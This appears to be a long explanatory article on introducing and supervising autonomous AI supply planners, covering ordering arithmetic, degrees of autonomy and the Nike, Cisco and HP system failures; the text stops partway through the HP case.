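# Introducing, supervising and rolling back autonomous AI planners in company supply decisions

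## What an autonomous planner decides

Supply planning means deciding how much of each product a company should buy or make, and when. Buyers once did this with stock cards and experience. Later, software calculated the quantities and a buyer approved them. An autonomous planner is software that forecasts demand or sets orders and carries out its decisions without a person approving each one. A typical use is replenishment, which means ordering more of a product to restore its stock. Some of these planners use a few lines of arithmetic, and others learn from years of sales data. Vendors now also offer versions that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

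How a company should introduce an autonomous planner, supervise it and take back its authority depends on what the planner decides. One ordinary product can illustrate this.

### From a sale to a delivery

A chain of kitchen shops might sell about 100 water filters a day. Its tills send each sale to the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the shared company software that records orders, stock, purchases and accounts. By evening, the system holds three figures that matter for the next order: how many filters the chain has on hand, how many are on order from the supplier, and how many customers have paid for but not yet received.

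Forecasting software uses the sales history to estimate demand for the coming weeks. Ordering software compares that forecast with the three stock figures and calculates how much to order. The chain then sends the supplier a purchase order, a formal order that can become a binding contract. The supplier makes the filters or picks them from stock and ships them, warehouse staff count them on arrival, and the ERP system moves them from "on order" to "on hand". The time between placing the order and receiving the goods is called the lead time, and here it is 20 days.

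An autonomous planner can take over any part of this sequence. It may only update the forecast, or it may also choose the quantity, supplier and day and send the purchase order. Either way, it relies on stock records rather than the physical stock. If a pallet of 200 filters gets wet and nobody writes it off, the planner still counts those filters as available. It then orders 200 too few, and the order looks normal.

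### The order-up-to rule

Many ordering systems, old and new, rest on one piece of arithmetic. The order-up-to level is a target for stock on hand plus stock on order, less unfilled customer orders, and each order restores the total to that target:

order-up-to level = forecast per day × (lead time + review interval) + safety stock

The review interval is the time between one chance to order and the next. The chain reviews its stock daily, so the interval is one day. The formula includes it because an order placed tonight arrives in 20 days, while tomorrow's order arrives in 21. The stock on hand and on order once tonight's order is placed must therefore last 21 days. At 100 filters a day, the chain needs 2,100 filters.

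Safety stock is extra stock that the chain holds against uncertain demand. Suppose daily sales have a standard deviation of 30 units, so they typically differ from the average by about that much. If each day's sales are independent, good and bad days partly cancel out, and the standard deviation over 21 days is 30 × √21, or about 137 units. The chain multiplies this by a safety factor of 1.65 to get a safety stock of about 227 units, which brings the order-up-to level to about 2,327 units.

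Suppose the ERP system tonight shows 290 filters on hand, 1,940 on order and 10 owed to customers. Stock on hand plus stock on order, minus the 10 owed, comes to 2,220, and the order is for 107 filters.

The factor of 1.65 is a business choice. If demand follows a bell curve, this factor leaves about a one-in-twenty chance that sales over 21 days will exceed the level. A factor of 2.33 would cut the chance to about one in a hundred and raise the safety stock to about 320. Somebody has to decide whether the lower risk is worth the shelf space for the extra 93 filters.

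The calculation also depends on its assumptions, and the one about lead time is usually the weakest. The formula above treats the 20 days as certain. If the lead time has a standard deviation of three days, the uncertainty over the period rises from 137 units to 330, and the safety stock from 227 to about 545, so an unreliable supplier can matter more than variable demand. An error in the recorded lead time is even worse. If the ERP system shows 20 days but deliveries take 30, the level should be about 3,376, and the planner will keep the chain about 1,050 filters short even though it follows its rule exactly.

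About 2,000 of the 2,327 units are normally on order, spread across some twenty purchase orders at various stages of production and transport. A manager who switches the planner off tonight stops tomorrow's order, but the orders it placed over the last twenty days are still outstanding.

The rule also affects every company further up the chain, because it makes orders swing more than sales. If demand rises from 100 filters a day to 110 and the forecast rises with it, the order-up-to level goes up by 10 × 21, or 210 units. That day's order is therefore 320 filters, 110 to replace those sold and 210 to reach the new level. A 10% rise in demand has roughly tripled the order. The same thing happens on a smaller scale every day, even when demand has no trend. If the forecast is the average of the last 28 days, each order equals 1.75 times today's sales minus 0.75 times the sales of 28 days ago,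 and the standard deviation is about 57 for orders, compared with 30 for sales. A supplier that applies a similar rule to those orders passes still larger swings to the factory. This growth in order swings from the retailer up to the factory is called the bullwhip effect. Companies add to it when they save up orders to fill a truck, buy ahead during a price promotion, or ask for more than they need because they expect the supplier to ration. It can happen without anyone making a mistake, and longer lead times make it worse.

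### Why an order weighs more than a forecast

A forecast is a number in a database and has no effect outside it until somebody acts on it. Before then, the chain can change it from 100 to 130 in the morning and back to 100 in the afternoon without consequence.

A purchase order is different because other people act on it. Once the supplier accepts, the chain owes money for the goods. The supplier buys material and gives the order machine time that another customer might have used, and a haulier books space. Cancelling on the first day may take one phone call. By the tenth day the supplier has made the filters, and by the nineteenth they are on a lorry. If the order was based on an inflated forecast, the chain must still pay for goods it may have to sell at a loss.

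Ordering too little is just as hard to undo, because a correction takes at least the full lead time to arrive unless the chain pays for faster transport. Brad Forester, who runs the logistics consultancy JBF Consulting, told TechTarget that companies hold back from using AI in complex supply decisions partly because a wrong decision means empty shelves, and missed shipment agreements can bring penalties.

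Forecasting and ordering overlap somewhat. Many companies share their forecasts with suppliers, who may buy material based on them, so a forecast can also cost somebody money. A forecast that feeds straight into automatic ordering is in effect an order with a short delay. Whether a person checks a product's output before it reaches the supplier therefore matters more than whether the vendor calls it a forecasting tool.

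### Four degrees of autonomy

That person can be involved at several points in the decision. A good way to find out which is to see what happens to the order for 107 filters when the buyer is off sick.

| Degree of autonomy | What the software does with the order | If nobody looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| It advises | Shows the quantity to a buyer, who writes the order | No order leaves |
| It acts after approval | Prepares the purchase order and holds it | No order leaves |
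| It acts unless stopped | Announces the order and sends it at a set hour | The order leaves |
| It acts and reports | Sends the order and lists it afterwards | The order leaves |

Coca-Cola's Perfect Basket advises retailers on what to order. In a recent campaign, 83% of the participating retailers followed its advice, according to PYMNTS's *Coca-Cola's AI Just Solved Retailers' Inventory Headache* (2026). That figure does not show whether the shops sold what they bought, and Coca-Cola sells the products that its system recommends.

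*From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Saravanan Venkatachalam and Arunachalam Narayanan, Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) gives a detailed example of software that acts after approval. Five days into a month, a monitoring agent at a consumer-goods manufacturer detected sales in one region running more than 5% above plan. Other programs revised the regional forecast, projected a stockout within 14 days, and compared remedies. They recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse, which the planning staff could approve or refuse. The reported benefit is a projection from a simulation, in which the service level fell from 96% to just over 80% without the transfer.

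Venkatachalam and Narayanan call this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", in contrast to the older "human-in-the-loop" routine, in which staff run the planning software themselves every week or month. Others often use "on the loop" for software that acts unless somebody stops it. Because the phrase is an unreliable sign of who has authority, a company buying such a system would do better to ask the sick-day question.

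Approval can also become a formality. A buyer with an hour to check 1,500 proposed orders has 2.4 seconds for each and is unlikely to stop many. Although the software formally needs approval, in practice it acts unless stopped. The usual remedy is to combine different degrees of autonomy: the planner sends small routine orders by itself, a guardrail (a fixed limit, such as a maximum order or budget) blocks large ones, and a person handles exceptions, the cases the automated process cannot complete or must pass on.

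### Rules, learned models and language-model agents

The software's level of authority is separate from how it calculates order quantities. A rule-based planner applies a formula, such as the order-up-to rule, with settings that people chose. The same inputs always give the same order, which a buyer can check with a calculator.

Learned models replace part of the formula with patterns from data. A forecasting model might learn from past sales how a price cut or a holiday changes demand, and then supply the "100 a day" that the rule uses. A learned ordering model produces the order quantity directly. Neither kind of model is new. Wade McDaniel of the research and advisory firm Gartner reports that the supply chain executives he met this year agreed that AI had been part of their processes for at least a decade. He also names machine learning as a technique that can automate forecasting (McDaniel,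 2026). Forecasting that runs without frequent manual input is called "touchless" forecasting, and Gartner (2025) expects 70% of large organisations to adopt AI-based forecasting by 2030.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads instructions and data, chooses a next step, and calls other software to carry it out. In the design that Venkatachalam and Narayanan describe, the language model turns a plain-English request into settings, calls separate forecasting and optimisation models to work out the quantities, and explains their results to staff. In other designs, the language model chooses the order quantities itself, which makes it harder to supervise than conventional optimisation. Gartner's analysts, writing about warehouses in MH&L's *Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*, credit conventional optimisation with transparency and repeatability,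 whereas a language-model agent given the same figures twice can place different orders.

The method a planner uses doesn't determine how much authority it has. A fixed rule from the 1990s may send thousands of orders a night without anyone checking them, while the newest language-model agent may only answer a buyer's questions. When a company announces that "AI" does its ordering, readers still don't know which method it uses or what the system can decide without a person's approval.

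### How far autonomy has gone in late 2026

Vendors have reason to blur the distinction between conventional automation and autonomous planning. Their marketing is now dominated by the word "agentic", which describes software that carries out a task of several steps by itself. In May, Gartner (2026) warned of "agent washing", the relabelling of conventional automation as agentic. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx said that autonomous planning software would have to generate plans, select the best one and execute it without human intervention. Most current products fall short of that. Their agentic features mainly interpret questions, make recommendations and hold conversations, which makes the software more pleasant to use but does little to change how people make decisions. Snoeckx added that vendors who promise end-to-end autonomous planning before 2027 are overstating what is possible.

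His advice on which tasks to automate depends on how serious an error would be. Traditional automation suits simple, repetitive work. Current AI agents can take on high-volume planning tasks of medium complexity where the risk is low. Gartner's examples are forecasting without human intervention for products with stable demand and automated changes to replenishment settings. For now, agents are poorly suited to negotiation between companies and to decisions with shifting cost trade-offs.

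This is sensible, but the second example needs more caution than it seems to, because replenishment settings are the inputs to the order-up-to rule. An agent that raises the safety factor for the filters from 1.65 to 2.33 in effect orders 93 more filters without writing a purchase order, and making the same change across 10,000 products would spend a good deal of money. The risk is low only if a guardrail limits how far and how often the agent can change the settings.

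In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. By the autumn, its forecast for planning was much lower. IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026) reported that Gartner expected only 5% of the organisations automating their planning to make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030. The two figures measure different things, and both could prove right if most disruptions are minor, such as a late lorry. There is still some tension between them, and the later forecast is closer to what companies say about themselves.

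In late 2025, Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. IT-Online reports that 83% of the organisations had put $3 million or more into automating their planning. But only about 30% of companies report measurable value from AI in planning, according to the consultancy BCG. MH&L's *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* cites a Capgemini survey of 1,000 executives, in which 22% said their organisation had piloted or implemented AI agents in its supply chain, up from 16% in 2025. But the share who expect fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%.

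A few companies do report using software that orders by itself. PYMNTS's *Costco Trusts AI to Reorder Drugs. Most Retailers Won't* (2026) reports that Costco's pharmacies use AI to compare drug prices across suppliers and restock automatically. It also reports that Ron Vachris, the chief executive, told investors in December 2025 that the system "autonomously and predictively reorders inventory" and had lifted in-stock levels above 98%. That figure is Costco's own, and it is weak evidence of good ordering because a company can also raise availability by holding more stock. Vachris's description fits a learned forecasting model combined with an ordering rule at least as well as it fits a language-model agent.

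Other deployments are more modest. Jack Dell'Accio, who runs the mattress maker Essentia, connected his own AI tools to the company's ERP system, so that every sale, purchase order and change in freight costs updates his purchasing projections. He told TechTarget that this had stopped him from overbuying raw materials. The technology chief of Guitar Center, an American chain of music shops, said in Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) that the company sees opportunities for AI in forecasting and inventory placement but still deals with its vendors through traditional purchase orders and shipping notices.

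Vendors make the boldest claims, some of them about the task that Gartner advises against. The software company Pactum says on its website that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Duvo.ai sells a system that reads suppliers' price proposals, estimates what each product should cost, and accepts or rejects the proposals on the retailer's behalf. But its chief executive, Tomas Cupr, told Modern Retail that "you cannot expect this to be fully autonomous". When a supplier becomes angry or turns down too many offers, the system passes the conversation to the retailer's staff.

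Vendors also disagree about what holds customers back. David Vallejo of SAP, one of the largest makers of ERP systems, told TechTarget that the technology is probably more mature than customers' trust in it, and that companies can already let many lower-impact decisions run "lights out", with no person involved. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, which sells supply chain software, attributed more of the problem to the technology, saying that agents do well on highly structured work such as loading trucks but struggle in conditions their programmers didn't plan for. Gartner has cited problems with both trust and technology. Gartner (2025) listed opaque algorithms and lack of trust among the barriers to autonomous planning in November 2025, and by May its analysts were saying that most products could not yet do the job.

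Burchett's account fits the filter example better. On a steady day with 100 sales, a textbook formula orders well enough, and a buyer risks little by trusting it. The expensive days are those when demand jumps or a record is wrong, and a buyer who has watched a planner only on steady days has learned very little about how it handles them.

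## Nike and Cisco in 2001: forecasts trusted too far

In the first half of 2001, Nike and Cisco each told investors that it had paid for large quantities of goods that nobody wanted. At Nike, the shoe maker, the records were wrong. At Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, demand fell. Neither company ran a strictly autonomous planner, since people worked with the software throughout, but both committed money to an estimate of demand without a good way to find out that it was wrong.

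### How Nike's forecasts became factory orders

Nike had long been able to plan with little forecasting. Under its Futures programme, begun in 1975, shops ordered shoes six months ahead in return for guaranteed delivery and a discount. Nike passed the orders on to contract factories in Asia. By 1998 it was handling orders through 27 separate systems around the world, all poorly connected to its head office in Oregon, according to *Nike Rebounds* in CIO, a magazine for technology executives. Nike decided to replace them with one ERP system from SAP and to add planning software from i2 Technologies, a company in Dallas.

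Nike bought two programs from i2, a demand planner and a supply planner. The demand planner used past sales to predict demand for each product. The supply planner turned those predictions into a production plan for specific products, which led to factory orders. Nike began installing both in 1999 instead of waiting for the SAP system, so the programs had to exchange data with the old order systems as well as with each other.

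They did this badly. The two programs followed different business rules and stored data in different formats. Nike had customised them so heavily to fit its old systems that a single entry could take a minute to record. Baseline, another technology magazine, reports that staff waited up to three minutes for a screen to load. Nike also used tens of millions of product numbers, and the software often crashed under that load.

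Slow screens wasted some staff time at Nike, but the expensive errors reached the factories after the software went into use in the summer of 2000. The system dropped some orders and duplicated others. Some of the duplicates arose because staff entered orders in both the old and the new systems, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*, which cites a report in InformationWeek. Factories received far too many orders for the Air Garnett, a basketball shoe, while orders for the more popular Air Jordan disappeared.

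The demand planner also deleted order data six to eight weeks after staff entered it, so Nike's planners could no longer look up what they had asked each factory to make. In the water-filter example, stock on order is one of the three figures that determine tonight's order. If shoes take six months to arrive and order records are deleted after eight weeks, less than a third of the goods on order are still on record. The deletions made the duplicate orders much harder to spot, though they may not have caused them.

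CIO drew many of these details from court papers filed by shareholders who were suing the two companies and had an incentive to make the project look bad. But Nike's own managers conceded the main points. According to CIO, the company said that the software was slow, poorly integrated and somewhat buggy, and that its planners were inadequately trained before the launch. About 200 planners used the software. Roland Wolfram, then Nike's vice president of global operations and technology, said the company had felt safe because the i2 project was so much smaller than the SAP one. Gordon Steele, its technology chief, said of the planners' preparation that "you can never train enough". That applies to any project, so it doesn't explain why Nike launched this one when it did.

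After Nike found the errors, it needed programmers, quality-assurance staff and business staff to download the demand planner's output and load it into the supply planner by hand, as often as once a week. Consultants built databases to bypass parts of the i2 software and wrote new links between the two programs. Nike says it had fixed the problems by November 2000.

### A year of consequences

Nike told investors about the problems on 26 February 2001, three months after the repairs. Its *Form 8-K* (2001), a notice to the American securities regulator, cut its expected earnings for the quarter from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents. Philip Knight, the chairman and chief executive, said the new planning systems had led to shortages, surpluses and late deliveries.

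Clearing the surplus took longer still. In its *Form 10-Q* (2001), the report for the quarter to February, Nike predicted that the disruption would affect revenue until about November 2001. On an earnings call in June, Nike (2001) said that some of the surplus would last into the next quarter. By Nike's dates, the software was faulty for about five months, and the company expected the effects to last for a year after the repairs.

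The Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste* reports that Nike had 5 million surplus pairs of spring shoes for which it had no orders. Nike said it had found buyers for 84% of its overstock, which would leave about 800,000 pairs. Baseline mentions only "tens of thousands" of unwanted shoes at the end of Asian assembly lines. The 5 million figure fits better with a clearance that lasted most of a year and with the 10% rise in total inventory between November and February reported in Nike's *Form 8-K* (2001). At the same time, Nike was paying to rush popular shoes to market by air, which cost about $5 a pair, against 75 cents by sea, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Seamless Supply Chain Management*.

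Press reports at the time of the warning put the lost sales at up to $100 million, and CIO later put them at more than that. The cut in expected earnings gives a rough check. The midpoint of Nike's forecast range fell by 16.5 cents a share. With about 274 million shares, that comes to $45 million after tax, or about $70 million before tax. At the previous year's gross margin of 40.5%, losing $100 million of sales would cost Nike about $40 million. Discounts on the surplus and the air freight could account for much of the remaining $30 million.

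But the software caused only part of the bad quarter. Nike's American footwear revenue fell by $125 million, from $859 million to $734 million, so it would have fallen even without the $100 million loss. The quarterly report attributes the fall to both weak demand, especially for mid-priced shoes, and the supply disruption, but does not say how much each contributed. Knight's statement suggests that Nike's earlier forecast had already allowed for weak footwear sales. If so, most of the surprise came from the planning system, though Nike had an obvious interest in blaming software rather than its shoes.

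### The $400 million question

Knight made the project famous by asking analysts, "This is what we get for our $400 million, huh?" The $400 million paid for a much larger programme than the i2 software, although many later accounts treat it as the software's price. In IT World Canada's *Nike blames financial snag on supply chain project*, an i2 spokeswoman said her company's software made up about 10% of the total. Baseline likewise gives about $40 million for i2 and says the other $360 million went on ERP and customer-management software over five years.

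Nike later told CIO that i2 had cost only $10 million, within a programme whose total cost had grown to $500 million, though CIO adds that some observers thought i2 had cost more. Nike's figure may cover licences alone, and the higher one for i2 may also include customisation and consulting, but that is a guess. On any of these estimates, the planners cost at most a tenth of the sum in Knight's complaint, and less than the fall in one quarter's expected profit.

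The companies also disagreed about whose fault it was. Bill Beecher, i2's finance chief, told the magazine CFO that Nike had declined to use i2's template for the clothing industry and that Nike's customised version had strained the software. He conceded that i2's consultants could have done better and been more forceful. Nike replied that i2 had overpromised on how well its software would connect with other systems.

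Most analysts sided with i2, according to eWeek's *Playing The Blame Game*. Brent Thill of Credit Suisse First Boston, who said he had been talking to people inside Nike, told CFO that poor information was probably the biggest problem. Rob McClellan of the golf company TaylorMade, a satisfied i2 customer, had heard from i2 consultants who also worked with Nike that Nike was loading too much sales history and forecasting too far ahead. But Gartner's Karen Peterson told Baseline that i2 had little experience with clothing and footwear, and Pallab Chatterjee of i2 eventually admitted as much, saying, "We're supply-chain experts, not shoe experts."

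Nike and i2 could both be right about each other. Heavy customisation would explain the slow screens, and inexperience at i2 would explain why nobody talked Nike out of it. The deleted and duplicated orders were technical failures, so MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Too Much IT Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, which lists Nike among its examples, goes too far in arguing that technical snafus are not the reason such projects fail. But neither company's account explains why Nike had no check that would have caught these errors before the factories started work.

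### What Nike changed

In the spring of 2001 Nike moved short- and medium-range planning for its sneakers from i2's demand planner to the SAP system, which relied more on actual orders and invoices than on predictions. CIO reports that Nike kept using the i2 planner for clothing, then a smaller business. But Baseline wrote after Nike's recovery that i2 was still the company's only supplier of forecasting software. Nike's continued use of i2 for clothing might explain part of the contradiction, but Baseline does not mention the move to SAP.

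Nike kept forecasting, since it could hardly manage 120,000 products in four selling seasons a year without it. Wolfram said the company still ran its models on past sales, but that "people look at it to make sure it makes sense". Planners rely more on the model for steady sellers. For new or volatile products, they give more weight to their own judgement and to conversations with retailers. This division is sensible because past sales contain little information about a new shoe.

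Later launches were slower and more careful. Nike had bought SAP's software for clothing and footwear companies in 1998 but waited for its second, more stable version. For the US launch of its new supply chain systems in November 2001, Nike shipped an unusually large share of its December orders early, then shut down the old system on 21 November. It kept its warehouses closed until 3 December and then increased activity in controlled steps. On an earnings call that December, Nike said it had spent more than 100,000 hours on training. Knight reported no significant harm after three weeks but was not ready to "declare victory".

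This launch differed from the first in several ways at once, so nobody can tell which precaution mattered most. The closure removed one known source of error, because staff can't enter an order in both systems when one of them is off. The early shipments meant that customers would already have much of their stock if the restart went badly. Nike could do this partly because its customers order so far ahead, whereas a grocer with three days of milk in its shops could not close its warehouses for twelve days.

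That same autumn, Nike's managers cut factory orders for the spring because the September 11 attacks had made demand uncertain. No model of past shoe sales would have led them to do this. Cisco's managers had faced a similar choice a year earlier.

### Cisco's inflated order book

Cisco's sales rose from $69 million in 1990 to nearly $19 billion in 2000, an average of 75% a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001). Its chief executive, John Chambers, believed that software could track orders, production and stock closely enough to anticipate demand. While Nike was still clearing its surplus, analysts told the Los Angeles Times that Cisco had one of the most sophisticated supply chains anywhere. Cisco claimed that this supply chain saved it nearly $700 million a year.

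Cisco's trouble began with a shortage. In late 1999 it expected orders to drop while customers prepared for the millennium bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates. Instead demand grew, and some customers had to wait months for their equipment. Mike Moone, a former vice president, said Cisco then overcompensated. Viranjit Madan, an engineer who left in November 2000, said the company had stopped following its "just-in-time" model, in which parts arrive only as production needs them, and built up stock.

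The waiting also led some customers to order the same products two or three times over to get them on time, according to Ian Bell, a middle manager who left Cisco in 1999. Suppose a telephone company needs 100 routers, the machines that direct data to the right recipient. It orders 100 from each of three dealers and plans to keep whichever delivery arrives first. Cisco sees orders for 300. If it assumes that demand will also grow by 75% in the coming year, as its sales had on average, it orders parts for 525. When the first 100 routers arrive, the customer cancels the other 200 and buys no more, and Cisco has parts on order for 425 routers that nobody needs.

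The example exaggerates, since only some customers ordered this way. But the effect reinforces itself. Longer waits encourage more duplicate orders, which look like growth and lead the company to buy more parts. When supply catches up, the duplicates disappear together. Bell said those orders stopped abruptly.

Cisco may have inflated demand further by lending customers money to buy its products. Orders financed this way are weaker evidence of demand than orders customers pay for with their own money. A shareholder lawsuit alleged that many of the borrowers were unlikely ever to repay in full. Cisco called the suit groundless, but it had set aside $700 million against possible defaults.

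In December 2000, large customers including Sprint and WorldCom cut their spending, and some smaller telephone companies went bankrupt. Failed internet companies began selling barely used Cisco equipment, which competed with new machines. In the spring of 2001, Cisco announced that it expected to write off about $2.5 billion of excess inventory. It eventually took a charge of about $2.25 billion for the quarter to 28 April; CNN Money's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) gives the figure as $2.2 billion. Cisco's inventory provisions for the whole financial year came to $2.77 billion, including commitments to buy goods from suppliers.

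### Could Cisco have seen it coming?

Chambers compared the collapse in orders to a flood that comes less than once a century. He told analysts that Cisco had "never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude". Larry Carter, the finance chief, added that demand had exceeded Cisco's expectations for most of 2000.

Carter's point deserves some weight. After a year of forecasts that turned out too low, raising them looks like learning from experience. Running short also risked losing customers, who may buy from somebody else if they have to wait months. Techdirt's *What Went Wrong At Cisco* (2001), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Cisco had planned to use the slowdown to work through its backlog of unfilled orders. Techdirt itself thought this would have been a smart move in a milder downturn.

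The flood comparison is less convincing. Internet companies that bought from Cisco's customers had been failing for nearly a year, and according to Techdirt's summary, Cisco discounted its rivals' warnings because it believed it was different. In the six months to January 2001, Cisco also set aside $338 million for inventory it might not sell, up from $154 million a year earlier (Cisco, 2001). Sales had grown by about 60%, so some increase was natural, but the provision rose from about 1.9% to about 2.5% of sales. This was a fainter sign, and would not have been enough on its own to predict a collapse.

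Cisco's sales figures are harder to explain away. If sales had kept growing at 60%, the quarter to April would have brought in about $7.9 billion. According to Cisco (2001), it brought in $4.73 billion, only 4% less than a year before. A company that had planned for no growth would have been left with a modest surplus. Cisco wrote off a sum equal to almost half the quarter's sales because it had bought parts for continued rapid growth. Its managers could have avoided much of this loss without predicting the crash if they had asked what would happen to their purchases if sales merely stopped growing. Chambers's remark about models suggests that they had not tested a case that bad.

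If Bell's memory is right, a middle manager had noticed the duplicate orders before he left in 1999. Bell was speaking after the collapse, when warning signs were easy to remember, and he gave no figure for how common the duplicates were. Cisco could have found out without a theory of the economy, by asking its largest customers which orders they intended to keep.

### What a check could have caught

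Unlike Cisco, Nike relied on its software to carry orders correctly from one system to the next, and the errors were in its own records. A weekly comparison of factory orders with retailers' orders should have exposed many of them. The two totals would never have matched exactly, because about a third of Nike's revenue came from business outside the Futures programme. But a surplus of 5 million pairs should have stood out, especially since Nike already held its customers' orders six months ahead.

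Cisco's order records may have been accurate. Customers had placed the orders, so checking for missing or duplicated entries, as Nike needed to do, or for wrong product data, which later hurt Target Canada, would have found no errors. Cisco's mistake was to treat orders as demand and assume that demand would keep growing. To find that mistake, the company needed information from outside the order system, such as what customers had installed or whether they could pay.

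Neither case supports a simple argument for keeping people in charge. Nike's 200 planners were working with the software when the wrong orders went out. At Cisco, if Madan is right, people set aside a cautious purchasing routine and made the surplus larger. Human approval helps only if the approver has information the software lacks, or at least time to question its output.

The cases are less informative about AI planners that learn. Nike's demand planner projected past sales, and much of its trouble came from its connections to other systems, which a better forecasting model would not have fixed. A model trained on Cisco's sales in the 1990s would have learned from ten years of growth and might well have made the same mistake. If it also had data on cancellations and customers' finances, it might have detected the duplicate orders. We can't tell from the history which outcome is more likely,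 and it provides no evidence about language-model agents.

The Cisco case suggests a limit on testing a planner before it acts. A shadow run, in which the planner's decisions are only recorded and scored, could have exposed Nike's lost orders within weeks. But in a shadow run at Cisco during most of 2000, the most optimistic forecasts would have scored best, because demand kept exceeding expectations until customers stopped buying.

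## HP, Hershey and SPAR: orders lost when a new system went live

A shadow run can test a planner's decisions, but it cannot show whether real orders will get through new software once a company depends on it. The company finds that out at cutover, when live work moves from the old system to the new one. Cutovers went badly at the computer maker HP in 2004, the chocolate maker Hershey in 1999 and the South African grocery wholesaler SPAR in 2023. Customers wanted to buy, but all three companies struggled to deliver their orders.

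These companies mainly had trouble processing orders and running warehouses, rather than deciding what to buy. But an autonomous planner works through the same software, so it also depends on a successful cutover.

### HP's thirty-fifth migration

HP bought Compaq in 2002 and then had to merge two large collections of ordering systems. It moved them to SAP's ERP software one after another. Gilles Bouchard, who ran HP's computer systems and its supply chain, said in IT World Canada's *HP CIO points to issues in ERP project snafus* that the first 34 moves had gone well. The 35th, in the Americas, covered HP's Intel-based servers, the computers that run company networks and websites.

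HP had more than 70 systems to move, according to eWeek's *Migration Woes Cause HP Backlog* (2004). Even if each move had only a 3% chance of going badly, the chance that at least one would was 88%. HP had good reason to expect a failure, though it could not tell from its earlier successes which move would fail.

The fullest account is CIO's *HP's Supply Chain Lesson*, published in the United States as *When Bad Things Happen to Good Projects* (2004). Christina Hanger, the senior vice president in charge, had already moved five product groups without trouble. The server division was much larger than any of them, so she enlarged the contingency plan from those moves. She allowed for three weeks of problems and expected most to come from adapting the old order-entry system to work with SAP. HP built three weeks' worth of extra servers and took over an empty part of a factory in Omaha for customised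 orders, which it could not build in advance.

HP still took orders in its old order-entry system, which passed them to SAP for processing, and the problems arose at this link, as Hanger had expected. The two systems described products differently, and SAP could not process some orders for customised servers. For example, an old system might record an unusual component as a note on a standard order, while the new one needs a separate code for that component before it can send the factory build instructions. From the launch at the beginning of June until the end of the month, as many as 20% of server orders got stuck between the two systems.

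Programmers corrected the errors within four or five weeks. The disruption lasted six weeks by HP's count, twice as long as planned, and the backlog lasted longer. In mid-August, HP managers told customers at a conference that the company would recover fully by the end of the month, according to The Register's *HP's order system chaos to continue throughout August* (2004). In September, Ulf Zimmermann, who ran computer systems at AutoTradeCenter.com, told eWeek that HP had delayed every order he had placed in more than eight weeks. The Register's *Fiorina* (2004) reports that in late September, about sixteen weeks after the launch, Carly Fiorina, HP's chairman and chief executive, announced that the backlog was gone.

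### How a backlog outlasts its cause

A fault that lasts a few weeks can delay orders for months. For example, a company might receive 1,000 orders each working day, of which 200 get stuck between two systems. Staff can clear 80 of these exceptions a day by hand.

backlog = (exceptions arriving per day − exceptions cleared per day) × days

The backlog grows by 120 orders a day, reaching 1,800 after three working weeks and 3,600 after six. Programmers then correct the fault, and only 20 orders a day still stop. The staff can now reduce the backlog by 60 a day, so clearing it takes another 60 working days, or twelve weeks. Some customers are still waiting eighteen weeks after the launch. The numbers are invented and can't show how many people HP assigned to the work, but HP's delay followed the same pattern.

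Clearing capacity has a large effect because the backlog grows by the difference between how many exceptions arrive and how many the staff clear. With twice the staff, the company clears 160 exceptions a day, and the backlog grows by only 40 a day. It reaches 1,200 after six weeks, and once the fault is gone, the staff clear it in under nine working days instead of 60. For the same reason, a modest rise in demand can do a lot of harm. HP sold 19% more of these servers worldwide than in the same quarter of 2003, according to HP's quarterly report. In the example, 19% more orders would mean 238 exceptions a day, and with the original staff the backlog would grow about a third faster.

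Reserve stock, by contrast, covers every stopped order until it runs out. The company in the example could set aside 1,800 servers and ship them to customers whose orders have stopped. At 120 a day, this stock lasts exactly three weeks, and until then hardly anyone outside the company notices a problem. From the sixteenth working day, 120 customers a day go without. If the trouble lasts six weeks, twice as long as planned, 1,800 customers are waiting at the end of it.

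HP's reserve was also meant for a shortage of goods and factory space, but HP first ran short of information about its orders. The extra servers were models that HP could build ahead of time, while the orders that stopped were for customised ones. The space in Omaha was meant for customised orders, but the factory there couldn't build orders it hadn't received.

Staff supplied some of that information by hand. Insiders told The Register that HP employees stood inside lorries labelling shipments, and that senior executives had to approve rush orders for $50 parts. Fiorina explained in CRN's *Fiorina* that HP also sent some direct orders through resellers and shipped others by air. But CIO concludes that HP didn't have enough manual workarounds to keep up with demand.

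The delays may also have led customers to place duplicate orders. HP had promised Zimmermann mid-October delivery for servers he had ordered at the beginning of August, but it was quoting dates two weeks earlier on new orders for the same products, which gave him good reason to order again. According to The Register, Joe Nadler, an HP director, acknowledged to customers in August that some of them had probably needed to place multiple orders. Such duplicates would have inflated demand, as at Cisco, and lengthened the queue that HP's staff were trying to clear.

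Bouchard's remedy was a bigger buffer. He told CIO that he would have planned for five or six weeks of trouble, stockpiled more generic servers and opened a backup factory in Europe earlier. This would have helped, but extra servers cost money and might not sell, and if the trouble had lasted eight weeks, the buffer would only have postponed the shortage. Bill Swanton of AMR Research, a technology research firm, thought that HP should have had people watching for problems and a simple manual way of handling orders until the software worked. Swanton's plan is better by the backlog arithmetic, because clearing orders faster reduces the backlog every day that the fault lasts. But it would have needed enough trained people on the first morning, and a company that waits until orders pile up will have trouble finding them.

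### What the delay cost HP

Fiorina put the effect of the migration at $160 million. According to CIO, this was $120 million in backlogged orders and $40 million in lost revenue. HP could still collect the $120 million if customers were willing to wait. AMR Research estimated that the project itself cost $30 million.

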